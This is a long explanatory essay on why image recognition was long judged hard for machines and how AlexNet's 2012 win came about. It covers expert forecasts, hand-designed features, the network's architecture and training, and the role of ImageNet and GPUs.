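# Sudden gains on tasks once thought hard for machines, and what they show about expert judgement

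## Why image recognition was thought hard before 2012

Image recognition means getting a computer to name what a photograph shows. The program receives the strengths of red, green and blue at each point in the picture as numbers, and returns a label such as "cat" or "bicycle". Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1960s, and for most of that time it was a standard example of a task that computers did badly even though toddlers find it effortless. In 2012 a neural network won a large public recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the next year's entrants adopted its approach. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure tunes on examples, so nobody writes the rules it follows.

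Image recognition is a useful test of expert judgement because vision researchers had said a lot before 2012 about how hard it was and what solving it would take. Similar surprises came later in Go, predicting the shapes of proteins, language and mathematics. Other tasks stayed unsolved for longer than experts expected.

A difficulty judgement here means an expert's statement of how hard a task is for machines, with or without a date. It may be about time (machines will do this within ten years), method (whatever eventually works will need, say, a detailed theory of shape) or feasibility (whether the methods already known can do the task at all). An expert can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, someone who correctly says that current programs are close to the best they can do may still be badly wrong about how soon a better kind of program will arrive, and someone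 who names the right decade may back the wrong approach. Whether the experts were wrong about vision therefore depends on exactly what each of them claimed.

### Moravec's paradox

How hard a task is for people turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. By 1965 AI programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the results came as a shock. The best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec recounted this history and observed that what people do without effort can be the hardest thing to program, which is now called Moravec's paradox. His university had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster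 level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for these tasks. Deliberate reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. People are not very good at it, but until recently nothing else did it better. Moravec compared the nerve circuits of the retina with the edge-detecting programs of the day and estimated that matching one retina would take a billion calculations a second, the full power of a leading supercomputer, and that matching a whole brain would take ten thousand times as much. By this estimate, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or theorem-proving,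 and a million times less powerful at perception.

Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who was prominent in vision research both before and after 2012, gave a simpler reason why people underestimate the difficulty of vision in a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Most visual processing happens outside awareness, so people assume there is little to it, whereas somebody proving a theorem can feel the difficulty. Malik also said that even people who ought to know better still badly underestimate the remaining work after a quick early success. In many vision problems, the first 50% of a solution takes a minute and 90% takes a day, but 99% may take five years and 99.99% may not come in a lifetime.

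As a general law, though, the paradox is less well supported than its fame suggests. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan pointed out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting stock prices. Researchers mostly ignore these, so the tasks that remain are necessarily easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Narayanan also noted that people used to cite vision as an example of the paradox and stopped after the breakthrough of 2012.

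The objection seems right, and it limits the paradox's usefulness. The paradox explains fairly well why early researchers underestimated the difficulty of vision, but it doesn't predict when machines would succeed at it or which method would work. Moravec did offer an opinion on method. He listed neural nets among the well-publicised fads of the 1980s, each of which produced a simple showcase demonstration and then made little progress on real problems. That was a fair description of how things stood in 1991.

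### What makes a cat hard to describe

A programmer writing rules to recognise a cat might start with two pointed ears above a round face with whiskers. This rule fails if the cat is seen from behind, is asleep with its head tucked in, is black and in a dark room, or is cropped so that only its hind legs show. Rules added to cover these cases soon start to match foxes and cushions too. Even "ear" needs its own rules, because the program receives the picture as numbers, nearly 200,000 of them for a modest colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Moving the cat a little to the left or switching on a lamp changes most of those numbers, while the right answer stays the same.

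One object can cast an infinite number of different images on the retina as its position, pose, lighting and background vary. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo called this the core of the problem in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (2008). A cat's image varies further because its body bends. In *Cats and Dogs* (2012), Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues cited the scores of a powerful shape-matching program on photographs from a 2011 contest. On a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, the program scored 54% for bicycles, 31.7% for cats and 22.1% for dogs.

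Researchers could also be wrong about which recognition problems were hard, as an experiment by Pinto and colleagues showed. The standard benchmark of the time (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) was Caltech101, which had 9,144 photographs in 101 object categories plus one category of backgrounds. Random guessing gets less than 1% right, so scores above 60% looked like real progress. Pinto and colleagues built a deliberately crude model of the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex, using 96 filters that respond to edges at different angles and scales. The model had no built-in means of handling changes in position, size or pose, and they expected it to do badly. It got 61% right with 15 training pictures per category and 67% with 30, which matched or beat the leading published systems they compared it with.

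They then gave the same model a task that looked much easier because it had two categories instead of Caltech101's 102. The model had to tell cars from planes in computer-generated pictures. As they increased the variation in position, size and pose, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Raising the number of training pictures from 100 to 1,530 helped only slightly. In most of the Caltech101 photographs, people had framed the object neatly, and backgrounds tended to go with categories, so a program could score well without handling the variation that made recognition hard.

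### The Summer Vision Project

The most famous story about judging how hard computer vision would be goes back to a short memo by Seymour Papert at MIT, *The Summer Vision Project* (1966). The memo's plan is more modest than the one in the usual telling, in which MIT's AI researchers thought object recognition so simple that they gave it to undergraduates as a summer job.

Papert wanted the group's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system", and chose the task partly because people could work on pieces of it separately. The program would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region by its shape and surface, and then name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones. In July the scenes would contain only balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with a uniform colour or texture on each face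 and a plain background. In August the surfaces and backgrounds would become busier (Papert's example was a cigarette packet with writing on it), and tools and cups would follow. The program would name objects using hand-written rules, each pairing a pattern with an action. The pattern for a cylinder had one smooth convex face and another face with four edges, alternately straight and curved.

Eleven named people shared the work. One was Leslie Lamport, who later became well known for his work on distributed computing. His part of the program kept track of which areas of the picture it had already examined. In a note on *Summer Vision Programs*, which apparently describes this code, Lamport says he has no memory of it.

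Matthew Turk, a vision researcher at Santa Barbara, corrected the folk story in *50 years of computer vision* (2016), a message to a laboratory mailing list. He had once attended a class in which Marvin Minsky, a leader of the MIT group, said the group was less naive than that and had set one specific early goal, well short of general object recognition. Minsky said the group put an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, in charge to bring in a fresh perspective and shake things up a bit.

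The memo mostly supports Minsky, who was hardly a neutral witness, but it does not completely clear the group. Papert listed naming objects as the final goal and planned to move from plain bricks to cups in about two months. According to Moravec, the best robot programs of the early 1970s still took hours to handle a few blocks, though their task also involved moving an arm. The group therefore underestimated the time needed, probably by years, but for a much smaller problem than the one in the legend. Papert's whole design also assumed that people would write down the patterns, and that assumption lasted much longer than the schedule did.

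### Hand-designed features

By the 2000s researchers had largely stopped writing rules to describe whole objects. Instead, they designed measurements of the image, known as hand-designed features, and trained a simple classifier on labelled examples to make the final decision. Nearly every strong system before 2012 relied on these features.

A common starting point was SIFT, which Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, designed to stay the same when a picture changes in scale or rotation and to hold up under moderate changes of viewpoint, noise and lighting. SIFT summarises a small patch of the image by its gradients, the direction and strength of the change in brightness at each point. As the University of Washington's lecture slides *SIFT descriptor* describe, it divides a window of 16 by 16 points into a 4 by 4 grid of cells, then adds up the gradients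 within each cell in eight bins according to their direction. This gives a descriptor of 128 numbers. Brightening the whole picture by a fixed amount does not change these numbers, because they depend only on differences in brightness, and a shift of a point or two leaves most gradients in the same cell as before.

Parkhi and colleagues applied the method to pets in a fairly typical way:

- Their program computed SIFT descriptors every six points across the photograph, at four sizes.
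- It replaced each descriptor with the nearest entry in a dictionary of 4,000 typical ones, called visual words, which a clustering procedure had picked out from the training pictures.
- It then pooled them. It counted how often each word occurred in the whole picture and in each quarter of it, and discarded the exact positions. Five regions times 4,000 words gave 20,000 numbers for any photograph.
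- A support vector machine used those numbers to decide between cat and dog.

In its simplest form, a support vector machine computes a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the list of numbers for the picture, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A positive score means cat and a negative one means dog. Training chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the examples of the two classes. Parkhi and colleagues used a version that can also draw curved boundaries. The system therefore learned only the dictionary and the final decision, and people had fixed everything else in advance.

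Pooling makes the method more tolerant of changes in pose, since a patch of tabby fur counts the same in many different places, but it discards most of the information about shape. On a set of pet photographs, the basic version got 82.6% right, where guessing gives 50%. To do better, Parkhi and colleagues built in knowledge about cats and dogs, little of which would help with recognising bicycles. A pet's body bends too much for a shape model, so they trained detectors for the face alone, using boxes that people had drawn around each animal's head. The face detectors reached 94.2% on their own and about 95% when combined with the visual words. Naming the right breed out of 37 was much harder, at about 59%.

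An earlier judgement about the difficulty of image recognition had already proved wrong. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) proposed a test to keep automated programs off websites by asking visitors to pick out the cats among 12 photographs of cats and dogs. In user studies, people passed within half a minute 99.6% of the time. The designers estimated a computer's chance of passing at no more than one in 54,000, "barring a major advance in machine vision". A description of the photographs on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, mentions an informal poll in which vision experts thought that even 60% accuracy on single pictures would be difficult without such an advance. The poll is weak evidence because nobody has recorded who answered or exactly what they were asked, but Asirra's designers had relied on much the same opinion for a security product.

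The designers' claim held for about a year. In 2008 Golle, in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, reported 82.7% accuracy from support vector machines trained on colour and texture measurements. At that accuracy, a program gets all 12 pictures right about one time in ten, since $0.827^{12} \approx 0.10$. Parkhi and colleagues later raised the accuracy on these photographs to 92.9%, and the chance of passing to 42%. Golle had needed no major advance. The designers had underrated existing tools when they judged what was feasible.

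On a larger scale, the combination of hand-designed features and a trained classifier did seem to be nearing its limit. From 2010 the annual ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The usual score is top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses. Systems get five guesses because a photograph labelled "strawberry" may well contain an apple too. Guessing at random gives an error of 99.5%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that a team led by the electronics company NEC won in 2010 with 28.2%, and a team from Xerox won in 2011 with 25.8%. Both teams fed elaborate hand-designed features to support vector machines. *Large-Scale Image Classification* (Lin, 2011) describes how the NEC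 team used hundreds of parallel processes to convert all 1.2 million pictures within a day, each into a list of hundreds of thousands of numbers.

In a year, specialists had cut the error rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about a twelfth. The comparison is loose because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two contests, and the number of teams fell from 11 to four. In 2012 the best entry using the older methods had an error rate of 26.2%. Anyone extrapolating from these figures would have expected slow progress.

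### Doubts about neural networks

Neural networks, the main alternative, were already an old idea. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's output to calculate how each adjustable number should change to reduce the error. By the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read handwritten cheques. At one point one of his systems read more than a tenth of all the cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But networks performed poorly on larger and more complicated images, and many researchers moved on to other methods.

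Before 2012, most vision researchers doubted that neural networks could compete with their own hand-designed features. Malik, who has described this view, shared it. People joked at the time that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title made NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more likely to reject it. Malik told Hinton that to convince vision researchers, he needed results on the real-world datasets they used themselves, because they regarded the small datasets popular with machine-learning people as toys. This doubt seems respectable because it was about whether a known method could do the job, and Malik said what evidence would settle the question.

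Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, who built the 2012 network, added a prologue to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In it they recalled that, at about the time of their own result, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that a system built on neural networks taught the reader nothing about "how to design a vision system". Most vision researchers then believed, they wrote, that a vision system had to be carefully designed by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task, and that just showing a network pictures with the names of the objects in them would never be enough.

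The winners wrote this account after their victory, and the reviewers might describe events differently. But Malik, who was on the other side, confirms the general picture. If the prologue is accurate, the reviewers were making a claim about method. It was an odd claim to test, because even a network with a perfect score would not have provided the kind of insight they wanted.

The sceptics had evidence from the 1980s, when networks with many layers, which should have worked best, proved very difficult to train. Many researchers concluded that training one from random starting values was too hard. Krizhevsky and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect, but accept that nobody had the labelled data or the computing power to refute it at the time.

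### ImageNet and the doubts about data

Much of the missing data came from Fei-Fei Li, who began work on ImageNet soon after arriving at Princeton as a professor in January 2007. Li had built Caltech101 as a doctoral student and had noticed that programs tended to do better with larger and more varied training sets. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that a person recognises roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and Li wanted a collection on that scale. According to Understanding AI, she started from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and removed verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 things that could be photographed. She planned to find candidate pictures through image searches and have people check them.

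Checking the pictures nearly ended the project, because Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that hired Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do it. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years, with three people looking at each picture. The finished set had 14 million images. The leading vision conference accepted the paper in 2009 as a poster rather than a talk. Li then selected a smaller set with 1,000 categories and built the annual contest around it.

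Besides objecting to the labour, colleagues questioned whether such a large dataset would be useful. A mentor told Li, "I think you've taken this idea way too far", and many people doubted that the algorithms of the day would gain anything from so many pictures. Pinto and colleagues had just shown that a fixed set of features got almost no better with fifteen times the training data, and had warned that a collection with all the variation of the real world might be too hard to guide progress. After the 2011 contest, Li also began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms. The critics had a reasonable estimate of what more data would do for existing programs, but they had no way to know what it would do for a program that learned its own features. Nobody could find out without first building the dataset they advised against.

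### Karpathy's test on CIFAR-10

One judgement from this period is unusually complete because it includes a measurement of human performance, a number and the reasoning behind it. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford researcher who later helped write the history of the ImageNet contest, described classifying images from a standard benchmark by hand. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures, all very small, in ten categories such as bird, cat and dog. Karpathy wrote a program that showed one picture at a time and waited for him to press a key from 0 to 9. He classified about 94% of 400 pictures correctly and attributed his errors to images that were "really unfair".

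The best program at the time, by Adam Coates and colleagues, got about 80%. It resembled the pipeline above, with a dictionary of 4,000 typical patches and a support vector machine at the end. A dictionary of 1,600 gave 77%. Filling the dictionary with patches taken at random from the training pictures still gave 74%, and purely random entries gave 70%. Karpathy did not fully understand how the program did so well. He guessed that an overall blurry impression narrows the answer to two or three categories, and that a few telling details, such as a pointed ear or a patch of fur, decide among them.

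He thought it would be hard to go above 80%, and that improvements might be possible up to about 85–90%. His main reason was the small size of the training set. Birds appeared at every angle and magnification, and cats and dogs in every pose, sometimes with only the head in view. When he looked for the training picture closest to a given test picture, there often seemed to be no match. He said the forecast depended on how wrong he was about the lack of data.

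Programs came close to the top of Karpathy's predicted range almost at once. In the paper on their 2012 network, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also reported a small four-layer network that reached 89% on CIFAR-10. By 2015 the best programs had reached 95%, and Karpathy added a note to his post saying that the prediction was "way off". He had expected programs to keep getting at least one picture in ten wrong, but four years later the best ones missed only one in twenty. They also seemed to have matched his own accuracy, though his score of 94% came from only 400 pictures and so has a margin of error of about two points either way.

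Karpathy was estimating how much could be learned from a training set of 50,000 small pictures, which was no larger in 2015 than in 2011. He based his estimate on how much hand-designed methods had learned from those pictures. He set no date, so he made no mistake about timing.

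## How the 2012 network worked and why it came when it did

People usually call Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network AlexNet, after Krizhevsky's first name. The three worked at the University of Toronto and entered the 2012 ImageNet contest under the name SuperVision. AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, which learns small filters and applies each one across the whole image. The earlier winners used hand-designed features, but AlexNet learned every step from the pixels to the label.

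### From a photograph to a label

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the program rescales each photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels long, cuts out the central square and subtracts from each pixel its average value across the training set. It then takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels from that square. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives 150,528 numbers.

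The first layer has 96 filters. Each one is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 adjustable numbers, known as weights, and covers a patch of the picture 11 pixels square. At each position, the network computes

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ lists the 363 values in the patch, $w$ lists the filter's weights and $b$ is a constant. The expression $w \cdot x + b$ is the same weighted sum that a simple support vector machine uses to separate two classes. AlexNet computes hundreds of thousands of these sums and feeds the results of each layer into the next. The filter moves four pixels at a time, which gives 55 positions across and 55 down. The result is a map with large numbers wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the picture, such as a dark spot on a light background.

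Each filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so the first layer needs only about 35,000 weights for about 105 million multiplications. Sharing weights also means the network doesn't have to learn separately what a spot looks like on the left and on the right.

The network then pools each map, keeping only the largest value in each 3 by 3 block. The blocks start two steps apart, so a 55 by 55 map shrinks to 27 by 27, and a small shift in the leopard's position changes little. The older systems pooled only once, over large regions, and lost most of the layout. AlexNet pools over small neighbourhoods after three of its layers, so later filters can still use the rough arrangement of the parts.

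| Layer | Filters or units | Size of output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11×11×3 | 55×55×96, pooled to 27×27×96 | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5×5×48 | 27×27×256, pooled to 13×13×256 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3×3×256 | 13×13×384 | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3×3×192 | 13×13×384 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3×3×192 | 13×13×256, pooled to 6×6×256 | 442,000 |
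| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37.7 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

Filters in the second layer respond to combinations of first-layer patterns, and each later layer draws on a larger area of the photograph. After the last pooling, 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers remain. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before. The last layer gives each of the 1,000 labels a score $z_k$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

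$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

For a leopard in the test set, the only other labels to which AlexNet gave much probability were other kinds of cat.

Many of the 96 filters in the first layer came to respond to edges at particular angles, and others to blobs of colour. Pinto and colleagues had chosen 96 edge filters by hand for their crude model of the visual cortex, so the hand designers had the first step about right. The later layers did what no one had managed to specify by hand. Krizhevsky and his co-authors compared photographs using the 4,096 numbers from the last layer before the scores. The nearest matches to a picture of an elephant were other elephants in a variety of poses, even though the pixels had little in common.

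### Training by gradient descent

At the start, the weights are small random numbers and the network's guesses are no better than chance. Training measures the error with a loss, which for one picture is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the right label. The loss is 6.9 if the network spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 labels, and 0.1 if it gives the right label 90%.

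Backpropagation gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. AlexNet's version took the average slope $g$ over 128 pictures at a time and updated each weight $w$ as follows:

$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v - 0.0005\,\epsilon\,w - \epsilon\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w + v$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size. The term $0.9\,v$ carries over most of the previous step, which smooths out the noise from using only 128 pictures. The middle term pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Krizhevsky and his co-authors found that the network did worse even on its training pictures without this pull.

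The network trained on the full set of 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, which took some 840,000 updates and five to six days on two graphics cards. The step size began at 0.01 and dropped to a tenth of its value each time the error on a separate set of pictures stopped falling, which happened three times.

Researchers no longer designed the features by hand, but they still designed the network that learned them. In the prologue to the reprint, the three authors wrote that with enough data and computation "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks of this kind. But researchers had picked the number of layers, the filter sizes and the step size by trying out alternatives. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, July 2012) described a similar network as "very complicated" and credited the design to many groups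 working over many years.

### Why overfitting was the main danger

A network overfits when it does well on its training pictures by picking up their accidental details, and then does badly on new ones. AlexNet was at serious risk because it had so many weights, nearly all of them in the fully connected layers:

$$9{,}216 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096 \times 1{,}000 \approx 58.6 \text{ million}$$

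The network's three fully connected layers hold about 96% of its roughly 60 million weights. The five convolutional layers hold only about 2.3 million, but they contain almost all of the network's units and matter a great deal to the result. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error, the share of pictures for which the network's first guess is wrong, by about two percentage points.

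The labels supply little information by comparison. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, so 1.2 million labels provide about 12 million bits. That is a fifth of a bit per weight, while specifying only whether a weight is positive or negative takes a whole bit. A vast number of different settings of the weights could therefore reproduce the training labels, and most of them would label new photographs poorly.

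A 1998 paper on reading handwriting had put the danger into a formula. According to LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, theory and experiment both suggested that

$$E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} \approx k \left(\frac{h}{P}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The left side is the gap between error on new examples and error on training examples. $P$ is the number of training examples, $h$ measures how complex a function the network can represent, $k$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1. A bigger network needs more examples to keep the gap small.

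Counting weights somewhat exaggerates the problem, because $h$ need not grow in proportion to their number. LeCun and colleagues had already noticed that some of their networks with very many weights did reasonably well on new digits. They called this "somewhat of a mystery" and guessed that training from small starting weights keeps a network simple at first. But Krizhevsky and his co-authors found that AlexNet overfitted substantially without either of its two main defences, random cropping and dropout.

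### What each addition contributed

The team had added several features to the basic convolutional design. Some made training faster, some improved accuracy directly and some held back overfitting. For five of them, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the fall in error in percentage points:

| Addition | Fall in top-1 error | Fall in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
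| Larger network on two graphics cards | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour changes in training | over 1 | not given |
| Averaging over ten crops when testing | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The table omits rectified units, which the authors thought the most important of the architectural changes, because their benefit was faster training. A rectified unit outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is its weighted sum. Older networks used S-shaped functions such as $\tanh(z)$, whose slope is almost zero when $z$ is large, so the weights hardly change. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh units. The authors said they could not have experimented with such large networks without this change.

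The network ran on two graphics cards because each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network. Each card held half of the filters, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers, so each second-layer filter covers only 48 of the 96 maps the first layer produces. The table compares the two-card network with a one-card network that had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, so the gain came mainly from the network's larger size.

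Response normalisation divides each filter's output by a quantity that grows with the outputs of neighbouring filters at the same place in the picture, so a strong response from one filter reduces its neighbours' outputs. Overlapping pooling, described above, uses blocks three wide whose starting points are two apart. Earlier networks had mostly used blocks that did not overlap.

The team also altered the training pictures in ways that kept the labels correct. A crop of 224 by 224 fits into a 256-pixel square at about 32 × 32 positions, and each crop has a mirror image, which makes 2,048 versions of every photograph. These versions are nearly identical, so they add far less information than 2,048 new photographs would, but they teach the network that a leopard facing left is still a leopard. Random shifts in colour and brightness teach it that a change in lighting doesn't change the label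 either. In testing, the program averages the probabilities from ten crops: the four corners, the centre and their mirror images.

Dropout was the newest idea. During training, each unit in the first two fully connected layers had a 50% chance of being switched off every time the network received a picture. A unit therefore couldn't depend on particular other units to correct its errors and had to learn something useful in many combinations. During testing, all the units were on and the program halved their outputs, which roughly averaged the predictions of all the thinned-out networks. Hinton and colleagues compared this with a theory of sexual reproduction in which reshuffling genes favours those that work well in many combinations. Dropout doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed.

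The July 2012 paper comes closest to measuring dropout's effect on ImageNet. On images from the 2010 contest, a network without dropout had a top-1 error of 48.6%, while one with dropout had 42.4%. The best published result from hand-designed features was 45.7%. However, the network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because they overfitted badly without it. The gain of 6.2 points therefore measures the combined effect of dropout and the layers it made usable.

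AlexNet reached a top-1 error of 37.5% on the 2010 pictures, 8.2 points lower than methods using hand-designed features. The five additions in the table lowered the error by about six points in total. If their effects add up, which is doubtful, a plainer network with only rectified units, cropping and dropout would have beaten the older methods by about two points. That would still have been a record, but much of the lead came from small improvements made by one laboratory.

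### The entries that scored 15.3% and 16.4%

Accounts of the 2012 contest give AlexNet's top-5 error as either 15.3% or 16.4%. Both are correct, because ImageNet's official results list two SuperVision entries. The 16.4% entry used only the contest's training pictures and averaged the predictions of five similar networks.

The official winning entry, with an error of 15.3%, averaged those five networks with two more that had a sixth convolutional layer. The team had first trained these two on the whole ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, with 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories, and then on the contest's 1,000 categories. One such network had an error of 16.6% on its own, against 18.2% for a single ordinary AlexNet, so even with 1.2 million labelled pictures, the network could benefit from more.

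The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. It also combined several classifiers, each using a different hand-designed description of the image. A team from Oxford and a joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA followed with about 27%. The fairest comparison of the methods is 16.4% against 26.2%, because the 16.4% result used no extra training pictures. Even the single network, at 18.2%, was eight points ahead of the runner-up.

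### An old design with new data and computing

Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by 2012. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 alternated layers of local filters with layers that tolerate small shifts, a design that followed studies of the cat's visual system. Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained such networks with backpropagation. Their best-known version, LeNet-5, published in 1998, read handwritten digits using learned filters, shared weights, pooling and final fully connected layers. Adding artificially distorted digits to the training data cut its error from 0.95% to 0.8%.

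LeNet-5 had about 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. It took greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and was trained on 60,000 digits. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's architecture differed little from that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s, and AlexNet was "simply far larger".

Limited computing power was one obstacle to building a network the size of AlexNet in 1998. LeNet-5 has 345,308 connections, each requiring one multiplication per picture, and about 20 training passes through the digits took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor. AlexNet needs roughly 720 million multiplications per picture, for 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures. That is about 190,000 times as many multiplications in total, so the 1998 processor would have needed more than a thousand years.

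Ordinary processors closed much of this gap, and graphics processing units, or GPUs, closed the rest. A GPU is a chip made for drawing video-game scenes, with hundreds of simple processors that work at once. This suits a convolutional layer, which repeats the same calculation independently at thousands of positions. According to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), until 2007 programmers could use these chips for other purposes only by expressing the calculation as a series of drawing operations. Some did, and Raschka's *Machine Learning FAQ* traces the training of convolutional networks on GPUs back to 2006. Nvidia, the leading maker, then released CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its chips. The expense dismayed investors, and CUDA downloads fell for three years after 2009.

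Estimates of how much graphics cards sped up training vary. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's two cards trained it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports a smaller advantage, measured at a laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland. The laboratory's GPU program ran 10 to 60 times faster than a well-optimised version for an ordinary processor. At that ratio, AlexNet's training run of five to six days would have taken between two months and a year. A team could have waited for one such run, but it could hardly have tested all the additions described above.

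The other obstacle was a shortage of labelled pictures. *Convolutional Nets*, a set of 2010 lecture slides by LeCun, shows how much depended on them. On Caltech101, with 30 training pictures per category, a convolutional network got 29.0% right, while a support vector machine using SIFT features got 64.6%. Another dataset had 291,600 pairs of training pictures, showing toys from many angles, with shifted positions and cluttered backgrounds. On that one, the convolutional network had an error rate of 7.8% and a support vector machine 43.3%. The toy comparison overstates the network's advantage, because the support vector machine apparently worked from raw pixels without SIFT. Still, a vision researcher who judged convolutional networks by the standard benchmarks of the 2000s would have had good reason to reject them.

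ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li's group had finished in 2009, removed that handicap. But data and computing do not fully explain AlexNet's success, because the number of weights had grown much faster than the number of labels. LeNet-5 had one weight for each training digit, and its labels supplied about 3.3 bits per weight, while AlexNet had 50 weights for each picture and a fifth of a bit per weight. AlexNet was far larger, but without dropout its largest layers would have hurt its accuracy more than they helped.

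The conditions for AlexNet's win came together between 2010 and 2012. The contest's 1.2 million labelled pictures were available from 2010. Cireşan and colleagues were using the GTX 580, the graphics card on which AlexNet was trained, by January 2011. Dropout was published in July 2012, and AlexNet won the contest that October. Someone might have won with a somewhat weaker network in 2011, but that was unlikely before 2010. The researchers who dismissed neural networks for large photographs in 2005 were right about what anyone could build at the time.

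LeCun and colleagues had written in 1998 that better computers make larger networks feasible, and that larger networks need larger training sets. In 1989, a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than existed, so nobody considered it. They correctly identified computing power and data as the method's limits, but gave no date for recognising ordinary photographs.

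### Signs before October 2012

An early hint came in 2009, when Hinton's group trained a speech-recognition network on GPUs and the quality of the results surprised him. According to Understanding AI, he told a thousand machine-learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one and was refused. By mid-2012, Hinton and colleagues could cite several studies, some with large vocabularies, in which deep networks had beaten the established method of matching sounds to speech. With dropout, they cut the error rate on a standard test of clean speech from 22.7% to 19.7%.

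In January 2011, the Lugano group's networks set image-recognition records on handwritten digits, toys and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They did so without a preliminary stage of training on unlabelled data, which many people thought networks with many layers needed. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that such networks seemed to be the best image recognisers available, "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size", a condition ImageNet already met.

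The same month, a contest in recognising German traffic signs held its first round online. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* lists the Lugano group first, with 98.98% correct, and another team using convolutional networks just behind, with 98.97%. Judging by its name, the leading entry combined a network with hand-designed features. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the winning group, reports that in the final that August the Lugano networks had an error rate of 0.56%, against 1.19% for people. The best method without neural networks made six times as many errors as the Lugano networks, according to the same survey.

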